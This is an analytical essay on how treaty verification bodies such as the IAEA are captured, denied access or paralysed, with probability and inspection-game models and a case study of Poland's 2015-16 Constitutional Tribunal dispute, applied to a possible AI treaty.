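# Independent Verification Bodies in Arms-Control and AI Treaties: How They Are Captured and How to Protect Their Findings of Breach

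## What verification bodies do and what counts as capturing one

A verification body, or verifier, is an institution that gathers and assesses evidence on whether a party to an agreement is meeting its obligations. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the equivalent job for chemical weapons. Many treaties have no verifier. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate come under no oversight.

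Where a verifier exists, penalties usually follow a finding of breach, which is an official determination that a party has broken its obligations. A breach that nobody officially finds tends to go unpunished. A government that wants to cheat can therefore try to hide the cheating from the verifier or try to control the verifier. A government that wants a rival punished also has a reason to seek control.

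People who want international limits on artificial intelligence now have to design for this problem. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students for two days of work on its treaty data. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari concluded from that work that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate. Evidence on how such a body might go wrong has to come from older institutions, mostly nuclear and chemical inspectorates and constitutional courts.

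### How a suspicion becomes a penalty

Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, sets out a short procedure for reporting breaches. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the offending state to remedy the breach, and it "shall report the non-compliance" to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The procedure is close to automatic as written, but Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, reviewed the IAEA's cases and found that none had followed it that way.

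Iran's case ran from 2019 to 2026, slowly enough for an outsider to see each link of the chain separately: access, evidence, assessment, finding, political decision and consequence. The IAEA Director General's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) covers the early links. ("Safeguards" is the Agency's word for its inspections and accounting, and NPT stands for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.) In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible nuclear work at places Iran had never declared. Inspectors got into three, Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and Marivan in 2020. They saw no point in going back to a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004.

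Most of the evidence came from environmental samples. Samples from all three places contained man-made uranium particles, and some of the particles from Turquzabad were low-enriched uranium. Commercial satellite images also showed scraping and landscaping there from November 2018, a few months before the inspectors arrived.

Agency staff judged from this that Varamin had been a pilot uranium-processing plant between 1999 and 2003, and that containers from it had ended up at Turquzabad. They also recorded that Varamin's history could not explain all the kinds of particle found at Turquzabad, a detail that a body with a fixed conclusion might have left out. Iranian officials replied that there had been no nuclear activity at either place. For Marivan, Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles, and the IAEA stopped pursuing the matter without changing its view that undeclared nuclear-related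 work had gone on there.

Technical staff do the work up to this point, but the Board, which consists of governments, makes the finding. On 12 June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. Its resolution, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), determined that Iran's failures to cooperate over the undeclared sites constituted non-compliance. It separately determined that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.

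That second determination rests on paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, reports that its negotiators wanted the Board to be able to act even without a definitive finding of non-compliance. This was reasonable, since inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. He adds that IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of "non-compliance", which leaves the Board wide discretion. By his count, the Agency had reported six states for non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Findlay counts eight because he includes South Korea and Egypt. Both had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments, and the Director General told the Board so, but the Board made no formal finding against either.

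The Board then makes a political decision about whether to pass the finding on. Article XII.C obliges it to report, but Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, noted in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the article sets no time limit. The Board used that gap in September 2005, when it found Iran in non-compliance but put off the report until February 2006. It used the gap again in June 2025, this time delaying for fifteen months. The four governments behind the eventual resolution listed each postponement in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), and conceded that reporting had been mandatory all along. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions.

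Yet another body, the UN Security Council, decides the consequences. After the 2006 report, it ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In 2026, Russia and China voted against the IAEA board's referral. When the Council met on 27 October, 11 members voted to adopt the agenda, Russia and China voted against, and two abstained, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Russia and China could not veto that procedural vote, but either could veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

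### Capture, denial of access and paralysis

A verifier can fail at several of these links, but a body is captured only when an interested party controls its conclusions while the body keeps its formal authority. In 2021, for example, El Salvador's legislature dismissed the judges of the Constitutional Chamber and seated replacements, and the chamber kept issuing binding rulings with the same powers. People often use "capture" for all of these failures, but the narrower meaning is more useful.

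Denial of access means keeping a verifier from the sites, people or data it needs, without controlling what it concludes. North Korea did this in 2002 when it expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Iran has done it more gradually. The IAEA pulled its inspectors out of Iran by the end of June 2025, after Israeli and American attacks began, and Iran has since kept them away from the bombed sites and allowed only occasional visits elsewhere. Iranian officials say the attacks made safe access impossible. That may be true of the bombed buildings, but Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that Iran was also withholding access to facilities that had not been attacked, except the Bushehr power reactor.

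The IAEA reacted to the loss of access as an honest verifier should. The IAEA Board's June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), notes in its preamble that the Agency was "unable to draw a conclusion" about Iran's previously declared nuclear material, which included a large amount of highly enriched uranium. The Agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states in the previous year, so the lack of one for Iran stood out. Under paragraph 19 it was also a ground for action. Iranian officials took the opposite view in their reply to the Agency's May 2025 assessment, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, which treated the absence of evidence of diversion as confirmation that the programme was peaceful. By that argument, any state could clear itself by denying inspectors access.

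Paralysis means leaving a body unable to decide, for example through vacancies, quorum rules, lack of money or an expired mandate. A recent case is the Security Council committee that oversees sanctions on Iran, which is not a verifier but was paralyzed by the same mechanism. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that China and Russia again rejected the committee's legitimacy, which effectively blocked its work without anyone having to change its opinion. When a body stalls, the default outcome follows, which is whatever happens under the treaty if nobody takes a decision.

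A verifier that is denied access admits on the record that it does not know, and a paralysed one misses a deadline or has a vacant seat, so outsiders can see that something is wrong. A captured verifier issues an ordinary report with the usual signatures, and a reader who sees only the report cannot tell it from a true one. Capture also needs different remedies. Extra money or a lower quorum might revive a paralysed body but would not help a captured one. More access could even make capture worse, because a false all-clear is more convincing after a hundred inspections.

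Some conduct falls on the border between capture and other kinds of interference. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which its safeguards agreement formally permits, and the Director General complained that this seriously affected the Agency's work at the enrichment plants. Iran was denying access to particular people rather than closing off places, but if a state could keep rejecting inspectors until only friendly ones remained, that would amount to capture. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) notes that the IAEA had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained its confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. Such a list can help an inspected party (the state or company whose conduct the verifier is checking) prepare a great deal, but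 it doesn't give that party control over the inspectors' conclusions.

### Hiding breaches and inventing them

Either an inspected party or its rival can capture a verification body. An inspected party that controls the body will use it to hide breaches, which makes a finding of compliance suspect, while a rival will use it to invent or exaggerate breaches, which makes a finding of breach suspect. Anyone judging a report has to ask who could have wanted its conclusion.

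Iran's government says the IAEA has been working for its enemies. Its mission in Vienna accused the Agency of "politically influenced reporting" in September 2026, and its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the vote had ruined confidence in the Agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The accusation alone is weak evidence, because a guilty state and a wrongly accused one would both make it. But it is not absurd, since the United States co-sponsored the referral while at war with Iran.

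A better test is whether the body has ever gone against the party that supposedly controls it. Findlay describes how, in 2003, the George W. Bush administration pressed the IAEA's staff to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, because the word was supposed to trigger a referral to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want the word used. Lawyers advised Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, that he had discretion over the term, and he instead wrote of "breaches" of Iran's "obligation to comply". Goldschmidt thinks the two phrases mean the same thing, so the report still conveyed the facts. The agency seems to have been under pressure from several governments but controlled by none of them.

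The physical evidence also counts against the charge that the findings were invented. The inspectors collected the particles years before the war. Iranian officials have disputed where the particles came from, but the Agency says they have not offered a credible alternative explanation for those found at Turquzabad and Varamin. Albright and colleagues, who take a hard line on Iran, criticised the May 2025 assessment as too mild about Iran's weapons work.

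Capture is harder to judge in the Board than in the staff, because Board members vote as governments, with allies and grudges. Goldschmidt attributes the Board's refusal to adopt a resolution on South Korea in 2004 at least partly to political considerations, and calls it an unfortunate precedent. Such an outcome can occur without anyone directing it, when many members each have their own reasons to go easy on a friend. This is bias, and it damages later findings because Iran can point to it, but it is capture only if one interested party can reliably get the result it wants.

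### Who does the inspecting

A verifier's exposure to capture depends partly on who employs its inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues distinguish three models. In the most common, the parties inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the second model, the treaty creates a new organisation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW. In the third, the parties give the job to an existing organisation, as the NPT's parties did with the IAEA.

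*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts how often treaty-makers chose each model across 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33 agreements for the same 99 mechanisms, but the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify*, which analyses the same database, also gives 31.) The parties themselves run 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, or 95%. In treaties with more parties, they run 53% of the mechanisms, bodies created by the treaties run 26%, and existing organisations run 21%.

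Inspectors who work for the other treaty party are almost immune to capture by the party they inspect. But third countries know whose side these inspectors are on, so they have little reason to believe an American finding against Moscow, or a Russian one against Washington, beyond what they can check for themselves. They might accept a finding from an international inspectorate, which makes that inspectorate worth capturing.

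Treaty-makers seem to have wanted that credibility most where they expected disputes. A party demands a challenge inspection when it suspects another of cheating. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies, meaning new and existing organisations together, carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data (69%), although they run only 21% of all mechanisms. If each of the 13 is a separate mechanism, then 9 of the 21 institutional mechanisms allow challenges, compared with 4 of the 78 that parties run themselves. Thirteen is a small number, and part of the pattern may come from differences between large treaties and two-party ones. The count also covers what treaties provide for, and those provisions may go unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to invoke formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator is backed by a great power.

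### Why compare verifiers with constitutional courts

Treaty verifiers are few and their records are often confidential, so proven cases of capture are scarce. Constitutional courts provide more. A constitutional court is an adjudicator, meaning a court or panel that decides with binding force whether a rule has been broken. Like the IAEA, it rules on the conduct of those who appoint it. Politicians choose the judges who rule on their laws. IAEA member states choose the Board, the Board appoints the Director General with the approval of all members, and the Agency then inspects many of those same states. The IAEA Statute forbids staff to take outside instructions and forbids members to try to influence them. Constitutions contain similar protections, but in Poland after 2015 they did not stop a governing majority from seating its own judges on the constitutional court.

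The comparison with courts is weakest on access to facts. A court reviewing a law can read the law, but a verifier must first be let into the site it inspects. The history of courts is therefore quite useful for understanding capture and paralysis, but much less so for denial of access.

States can also leave a verification body or its treaty, whereas a government can rewrite its constitution but not withdraw from it. An IAEA member may withdraw by written notice, and the NPT has its own exit clause. Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to declare in advance that withdrawal after a finding of non-compliance is a threat to international peace, and that the state must surrender the material and equipment it received under safeguards. The Council has adopted no such general rule. Designers who make a verifier very hard to influence therefore have to consider that some states will leave or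 never join.

Finally, no single legislature controls an international body, whereas in San Salvador one vote in one chamber was enough. The IAEA's Board needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum and decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting, so even with minimum attendance and no abstentions, a captor would need 13 governments. Spreading control this widely also makes a captured Board slow to repair, because no national election can replace it, and amending the Statute takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all IAEA members. The difficulty of capture matters less to a state with an ally among the permanent members of the Security Council, since that ally can veto new sanctions whatever the verifier has found.

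## Calculating how much a finding is worth when the verifier may be captured

Capturing a verifier gives control over the penalty because of an argument with three premises:

1. A party suffers the treaty's penalty only after an official finding of breach.
2. Only one body can make that finding.
3. An interested party controls what that body concludes.

If all of these hold, the interested party decides whether the penalty is ever imposed. An inspected party needs nothing more, since it only wants to block the penalty. A rival that wants the penalty imposed also needs the finding to be sufficient, meaning that the penalty follows whenever the body reports a breach. The IAEA system doesn't meet that condition, since even a rival that controlled the Board would need the Security Council to vote for new sanctions.

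Safeguards work by making one of the premises false. Rules about who appoints the members, how they vote, who can dismiss them and who pays them are meant to keep an interested party from controlling the body. Creating a second verifier, allowing an appeal or publishing the raw measurements ends the body's monopoly. So do national technical means (a state's own satellites and other intelligence), since a government that sees a breach for itself may respond without waiting for the inspectors. A treaty can also drop the requirement for a finding. Under a snapback rule, penalties return automatically unless a vote stops them. The IAEA Board's power to act when the Agency cannot verify partly removes the requirement too.

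Requiring a finding before penalties also protects states that have complied. If one government's complaint is enough to start penalties, a rival can have a compliant state penalized without capturing the verifier.

A violator can benefit as much from a paralysed verifier as from a captured one, because there is no penalty without a finding. Honest members do not solve this problem, but changing the default outcome when the verifier reaches no finding would help. Access is not part of this argument because it affects only how often an honest verifier catches a breach.

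### How far a report should change a reader's mind

Outsiders seldom know whether an interested party controls the verifier. At best they have a rough probability that one does. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much weight a report deserves given that doubt. The figures in this section are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 20% of inspected parties are in breach, and that an honest verifier reports a breach in 80% of real breaches and 5% of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 200 are breaches and 800 are innocent. The verifier reports 160 of the breaches and 40 of the innocent cases. It gives the other 800 cases a clean report, but 40 of them are breaches. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of breach from 20% to 5% (40 out of 800), and a breach report raises it to 80% (160 out of 200).

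Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspected party has captured the verifier, and that a captured verifier always reports clean. Captured verifiers handle 500 of the 1,000 cases and report all of them clean, including 100 breaches. Honest verifiers handle the other 500 and issue 400 clean reports, 20 of them wrong. Together they issue 900 clean reports, 120 of them wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of breach from 20% to only about 13%. If capture is certain, a clean report carries no information and the chance stays at 20%.

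Capture by a rival, by contrast, makes a breach report less reliable. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a rival has captured the verifier, and that a captured verifier always reports a breach. In 1,000 cases, captured verifiers would produce 250 breach reports, of which 50 happen to be true, while honest ones would produce 150, of which 120 are true. Only 170 of the 400 reports, or 42.5%, would be right.

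| Who may have captured the verifier | Chance of breach after a clean report | Chance of breach after a breach report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 5% | 80% |
| The inspected party, 50% likely | 13% | 80% |
| The inspected party, for certain | 20% | (never happens) |
| A rival, 25% likely | 5% | 42.5% |

A report that goes against the suspected captor is worth as much as the same report from a body beyond suspicion. This applies to a breach report if the only worry is that the inspected party controls the verifier.

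In this example, the smaller risk of capture by a rival does far more damage than the larger risk of capture by the inspected party. Most states are innocent, so honest breach reports are rare, and a modest number of invented ones is enough to outnumber them. Captured verifiers produce 250 of the 400 breach reports, so a reader who thought capture 25% likely before seeing a breach report should think it 62.5% likely afterward. Evidence that others can check, such as the uranium particles from Turquzabad, is therefore especially important for an accusation.

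The calculation assumes that a captor always orders the same answer. A careful captor would let the body report small breaches, or breaches by states the captor doesn't care about, and order a false finding only when it matters. A record of unwelcome findings is therefore reassuring only if some of them harmed the suspected captor's interests.

It also assumes that guilty and innocent states are equally likely to capture the verifier, which is probably too generous, because a state planning a breach has more reason to try. If 80% of violators and 20% of innocent states capture their verifier, the overall capture rate is only 32%, yet a clean report lowers the chance of breach only to about 18%, compared with 13% when the capture rate was 50% for both groups.

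### What capture does to deterrence

A state deciding whether to cheat compares what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. Suppose a breach is worth 5 to the state and the penalty is a loss of 10, in the same unit. If the verifier catches 80% of breaches, the expected gain from cheating is 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3, so the state is better off complying. If there is a 50% chance that the state controls the verifier, the chance of detection falls to 40% and the expected gain becomes 5 − 0.4 × 10 = +1. The state is better off cheating whenever the chance of capture exceeds 37.5%.

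A heavier penalty can partly offset this. At a 50% chance of capture, any penalty above 12.5 would restore deterrence. At 90%, the penalty would have to exceed 62.5, and if capture is certain, no penalty is large enough.

Capture by a rival also weakens deterrence, because a state that will probably be condemned anyway gains little from complying. Suppose a rival controls the verifier with 50% probability. An innocent state then expects to lose 5.25, including the risk of a false alarm from an honest verifier, while a cheat expects to lose only 4, because it keeps the 5 it gained. With false alarms included, cheating becomes the better choice when the chance of capture exceeds one third, whether by the inspected party or by a rival. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, similarly found that bribery of enforcers and the framing of innocent people both reduce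 deterrence in ordinary policing.

Mathematicians have studied the version of this problem with an honest inspector since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of what became known as inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models a state that loses b if it cheats and is caught, and gains d if it cheats and is not. The state complies when its chance of escaping detection is below b / (b + d).

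Avenhaus assumes that a state loses its gain when it is caught, whereas in the example above it keeps its gain of 5 and suffers a penalty of 10. With forfeiture, b is 10 and d is 5, so the state complies as long as its chance of escape is below two thirds. Even with a 50% chance of capture, a state that cheats then has an expected loss of 1. A treaty can therefore deter cheating at a higher chance of capture if it can take away the gains as well as impose a penalty. Inspectors can supervise the dismantling of a centrifuge hall, but they can't easily take back knowledge or an AI model that someone has already copied.

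Avenhaus also considers false alarms, which make the problem harder. If a false alarm harms both sides, an inspector facing a state that always complies would rather not inspect, and a state that nobody inspects would rather cheat. Full compliance then requires the inspector to announce in advance how strictly it will check, and the state to believe it. The models also depend on what the inspected party knows. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines recovered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start checking.

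In these models, the inspector wants to prevent violations, and an undetected violation is its worst outcome. Capture by the inspected party reverses that preference, and a captured inspector can announce a strict policy and then ignore it. Inspection games can help work out how much honest inspection a treaty needs, but the designer then has to add a margin for the chance that the inspection isn't honest.

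For an AI treaty that margin could be expensive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. The agreement fails once the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs either country more than the pause is worth to it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each month a cheat could catch up faster and the countries need more monitoring. In Gan's illustrative example, the pause can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If cost rises in proportion to the chance of detection, a 50% chance of capture would have roughly the same effect as doubling the cost, because the countries would have to buy twice as much monitoring for the same deterrence.

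These calculations also assume that a penalty follows a finding. If vetoes block half of all penalties, a cheat gains 1 under an honest verifier that catches 80% of breaches, the same as under a verifier with a 50% chance of capture. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to detect forbidden AI computing, leaves open what response would be needed to deter anyone. Without knowing that, a treaty designer can't tell whether better detection is worth paying for.

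### Adding a second verifier

Suppose the inspected party has a 20% chance of capturing any one verifier, and an uncaptured verifier has an 80% chance of detecting a breach. With one verifier, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the party's expected loss from cheating is 1.4. If a second verifier sees the same evidence, a finding by either one triggers the penalty, and the two capture risks are independent, the party captures both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The chance of detection then rises to about 77% and the expected loss to 2.7.

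Independence is a strong assumption. If both verifiers depend on the same funder or appointing authority, whoever gains control of it may capture both, so the second verifier may add little. In the worst case, the chance of double capture is the full 20% and the second verifier adds nothing. If the correlation between the two risks is one half, the chance is 12%.

The risk of capture affecting the outcome depends on the rule for combining the verifiers' reports. Suppose a treaty has two verifiers, and a rival and the inspected party each have an independent 20% chance of capturing either one. If either verifier can trigger the penalty, the rival needs to capture only one, and its chance of doing so is 36%. If both must agree, the rival's chance drops to 4%, but the inspected party can then block the penalty by capturing only one, and its chance of doing so is 36%. With three independent verifiers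 and a rule that two must agree, the rival and the inspected party each have about a 10% chance of success. That is half the risk with a single verifier, but it requires three inspectorates, each with its own funding and appointments.

Having several verifiers protects against capture when they check the same thing, but splitting the work between them can increase the risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is, because a violator will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If one body checks chip factories and another checks data centres, and evading either check is enough to hide a violation, the violator needs to capture only one of them. If each body has an independent 20% risk of capture, the violator has a 36% chance of a safe route.

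National intelligence is the most independent second source in nuclear treaties, because the inspected state does not choose its rivals' satellite analysts. It would be weaker in AI treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states cannot reliably see what computations another state is running, so unilateral methods can show the broad scale of its data centres and power supply but not much more. The paper therefore recommends combining several imperfect methods, preferably in independent systems, and notes that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

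### Collusion between inspector and inspected

The probabilities of capture used so far were assumed. Economists have tried to explain them by asking what it would take to bribe a supervisor. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; published 1986) starts from the idea that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly affect how well it works. It models a principal who sets the rules, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and sometimes obtains evidence about it. In a treaty, these would be the member states, the inspected party and the verifier. When the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent can offer the supervisor a share of what it would save by hiding the evidence. To prevent this, the principal has to make handing over the evidence worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay to hide it.

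In the example above, a cheat facing a penalty of 10 would pay up to 10 for silence. Raising the penalty therefore partly defeats its own purpose, because it also raises what a violator will pay for a clean report. No treaty is likely to reward inspectors with as much as sanctions would cost a country. In practice, bribery is more likely limited by the difficulty of paying inspectors secretly, or by inspectors who wouldn't take the money. The payment need not look like a bribe. Where factories in India chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the ordinary fee was enough to give the auditors a reason to please the factories.

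Rewards have another drawback. Polinsky and Shavell found that paying enforcers for reporting violations can reduce or even eliminate bribery, but encourages them to frame the innocent. A bonus for each finding of breach would thus make a verifier less likely to hide real breaches but more likely to report false ones.

The cost of collusion depends on the kind of evidence. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, showed that in a model of this type the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, which usually means evidence that a supervisor can conceal but not forge. A laboratory result that other laboratories can reproduce comes close, while an inspector's impression that a manager was evasive is soft. Hard evidence is therefore a better defence against a rival who wants to invent a breach than against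 an inspected party who wants to hide one, since a captured verifier can hide a breach by not reporting it.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor has found from a deal, made beforehand, to stop looking. They find that the principal can sometimes ignore the second kind, depending on how likely supervision is to turn up anything and what it costs. For a treaty verifier, the second kind seems more worrying because there may be no evidence to suppress. If an inspector takes no samples from one building, the reports can still be accurate, so a later audit of them would find nothing false.

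A captor can also use threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a monitor whose reports nobody can verify and whom the guilty agent can punish for speaking. If the principal intervenes every time the monitor reports and never otherwise, the agent knows when to retaliate. They conclude that the principal should sometimes intervene without a report and sometimes ignore one, to hide whether the monitor reported. Treaty bodies could do the first by ordering some inspections at random, but ignoring a genuine report would be much harder to defend to the other parties.

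### Who guards the guardians

If someone is appointed to check a corruptible verifier, someone else has to check the checker. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) concluded that this regress need not make enforcement impossible. Some officials follow the rules because they believe in them, and he called the few with enough standing to keep others in line "intervenors". Voters can remove a corrupt official's superiors, which gives the superiors a selfish reason to act. He also described a circle in which guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so that every guard is watched.

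International bodies have no voters to act as a final check. They do have something like a shorter version of Hurwicz's circle, in which guards watch one another. The IAEA's staff inspect states, and states sit on the Board that oversees the staff. Such a circle works only if each guard is watched successfully, and a guard who can reward or punish his watcher can easily prevent that.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that monitoring is impossible if guardians have no ethical motives, each one monitors the next, rewards and punishments are limited in size, and any two neighbours can privately bargain away a punishment that would leave them worse off than a deal would. These assumptions can fail, since some inspectors are honest and secret bargains between neighbours are harder when a third party sees the same evidence. But adding well-paid supervisors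 to the chain is not enough by itself to make monitoring work.

Rahman (2010), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, found a way to check a monitor without adding another. His example is a restaurant owner who hires a man to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. She cannot check his work. If she pays a bonus for finding mismatches, he will invent them, and if she pays a flat wage, he may not bother to count. So she sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He can be sure of his wage only by counting and telling the truth.

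American agencies do something similar. Rahman cites airport security tests that put images of bombs on the screeners' monitors, and investigators who smuggled nuclear material across the border to see whether patrols would catch it. Treaty members could likewise send a verifier's laboratories samples whose contents the members already knew.

Such tests catch laziness and incompetence better than capture. Rahman concedes that his contract fails if the person who knows the answer passes it to the monitor, though he thinks adding a worker can solve the problem in some settings. A verifier controlled by an inspected party can defeat the test more easily, by doing honest work on every sample except its captor's. A useful test would have to include samples that the verifier couldn't distinguish from real evidence from the suspected captor's sites, and someone outside the captor's influence would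 have to run it. On a board made up of governments, the suspected captor may be one of the members who would have to approve the test.

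## Appointing members and setting voting rules (Poland, 2015–16)

How likely an interested party is to capture a body depends largely on who chooses its members and how many of them must attend and agree before it can act. In Poland, two successive governing majorities fought over both at the Constitutional Tribunal. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects each of the Tribunal's 15 judges by majority vote for a single nine-year term.

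### Ten judges for five seats

In May 2015, MPs from Civic Platform, the centrist party that had governed since 2007, were finishing a new act on the Tribunal. On 10 May President Bronisław Komorowski came second to Andrzej Duda, of the conservative Law and Justice party, in the first round of the presidential election. Two days later Robert Kropiwnicki, a Civic Platform MP, proposed an extra clause requiring nominations for all five judges' seats due to fall vacant that year within 30 days of the act taking effect. This let the sitting Sejm fill them before the autumn parliamentary election.

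Kropiwnicki argued that a new parliament wouldn't start electing judges until February or March, which could leave the Tribunal short of judges for about six months. Past elections gave him some reason to worry. *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015* (Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed, 2016) mentions research on eight rounds of elections between 2006 and 2010, in five of which the new judge took the oath only after the old one's term had ended. The report's publisher, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw, was not neutral, since it later filed a brief against Law and Justice's changes to the Tribunal. But it also criticised Civic Platform's clause, telling senators in June that the old Sejm should not fill two of the five seats.

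The Sejm elected all five judges on 8 October, at its last session. Three were to replace judges whose terms ended on 6 November, and two to replace judges leaving on 2 and 8 December. Law and Justice then won the election of 25 October with 235 of the 460 seats, and the new Sejm met on 12 November. Three of the judgeships therefore fell vacant in the last days of the old Sejm's term, and the other two under the new one.

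The five could not start work without taking an oath before the president, now Duda, who did not accept their oaths. Within a week, the new majority passed an act that reopened all five seats, and on 25 November the Sejm declared the October elections void. The Tribunal asked the Sejm not to elect anyone until it had ruled. The Sejm elected five new judges anyway on 2 December, and Duda swore in four of them at 1:30 the next morning, hours before the ruling.

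On 3 December the Tribunal ruled that a seat belongs to the Sejm in whose term it falls vacant. Three of the October elections therefore had a valid legal basis, and the other two did not. Duda had a duty to swear in the three validly elected judges. On 9 December the Tribunal applied the same rule to the new majority's act, so the new Sejm could fill only two of the five seats. Andrzej Rzepliński, the Tribunal's president, let the two validly elected December judges sit from 12 January 2016 and gave the other three no cases. Duda still did not swear in the three October judges. This left the Tribunal with 12 sitting judges and six people claiming the remaining three seats.

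### Law and Justice's case

Law and Justice had a real grievance. By the new government's count, judges chosen under the previous majority would have held 14 of the 15 seats if all five October elections had stood. The Polish foreign minister asked the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, for its opinion. Its *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016) accepts that the conflict began with the old Sejm. Government representatives also argued that there was a binding custom, because in 1997 an outgoing majority had left three seats for its successors to fill, but the Commission thought that one occasion was too little to establish a custom.

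In *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, Kida and Romanowski argue in openly partisan terms that the new Sejm was free to start the elections again, because an election is incomplete until the judge takes the oath and unfinished business lapses when a Sejm's term ends. They add that the Tribunal can review laws but not individual appointments, so its December rulings did not cancel anyone's election.

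The second point has some merit. In January 2016 the Tribunal dropped a case against the Sejm's resolutions on the ground that they were not laws, so it had no direct way to annul the election of a particular judge. The argument about the oath is weaker. Poland's constitution prescribes an oath for MPs and ministers but not for the Tribunal's judges, whose oath comes from an ordinary act, and the Venice Commission considered it mainly ceremonial. If the oath completed an election, a president could cancel any election by waiting for the next parliament. Duda was also inconsistent. He cited doubts about the October judges' election as his reason for delay, but he swore in the December judges at once, although the act reopening their seats was also under challenge.

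According to the Council of Europe's *Poland should settle its constitutional crisis* (2016), the Commission found that "both previous and present majorities" had acted unconstitutionally. The new majority did more damage. The Tribunal's ruling of 3 December 2015 corrected the old majority's overreach on two seats, but the new majority ignored the same ruling on three others and then changed the Tribunal's procedure.

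### A quorum the Tribunal could not reach

Vacancies had already prevented the Tribunal from deciding one question. On 9 December, when the Tribunal reviewed the new majority's first act, it had serious doubts about how hastily the Sejm had passed it. Striking the act down on that ground would have meant departing from a 2013 precedent, which only a full bench could do. A full bench then needed nine judges, but only ten were in office and two of them had withdrawn from the case, so the Tribunal left the question undecided.

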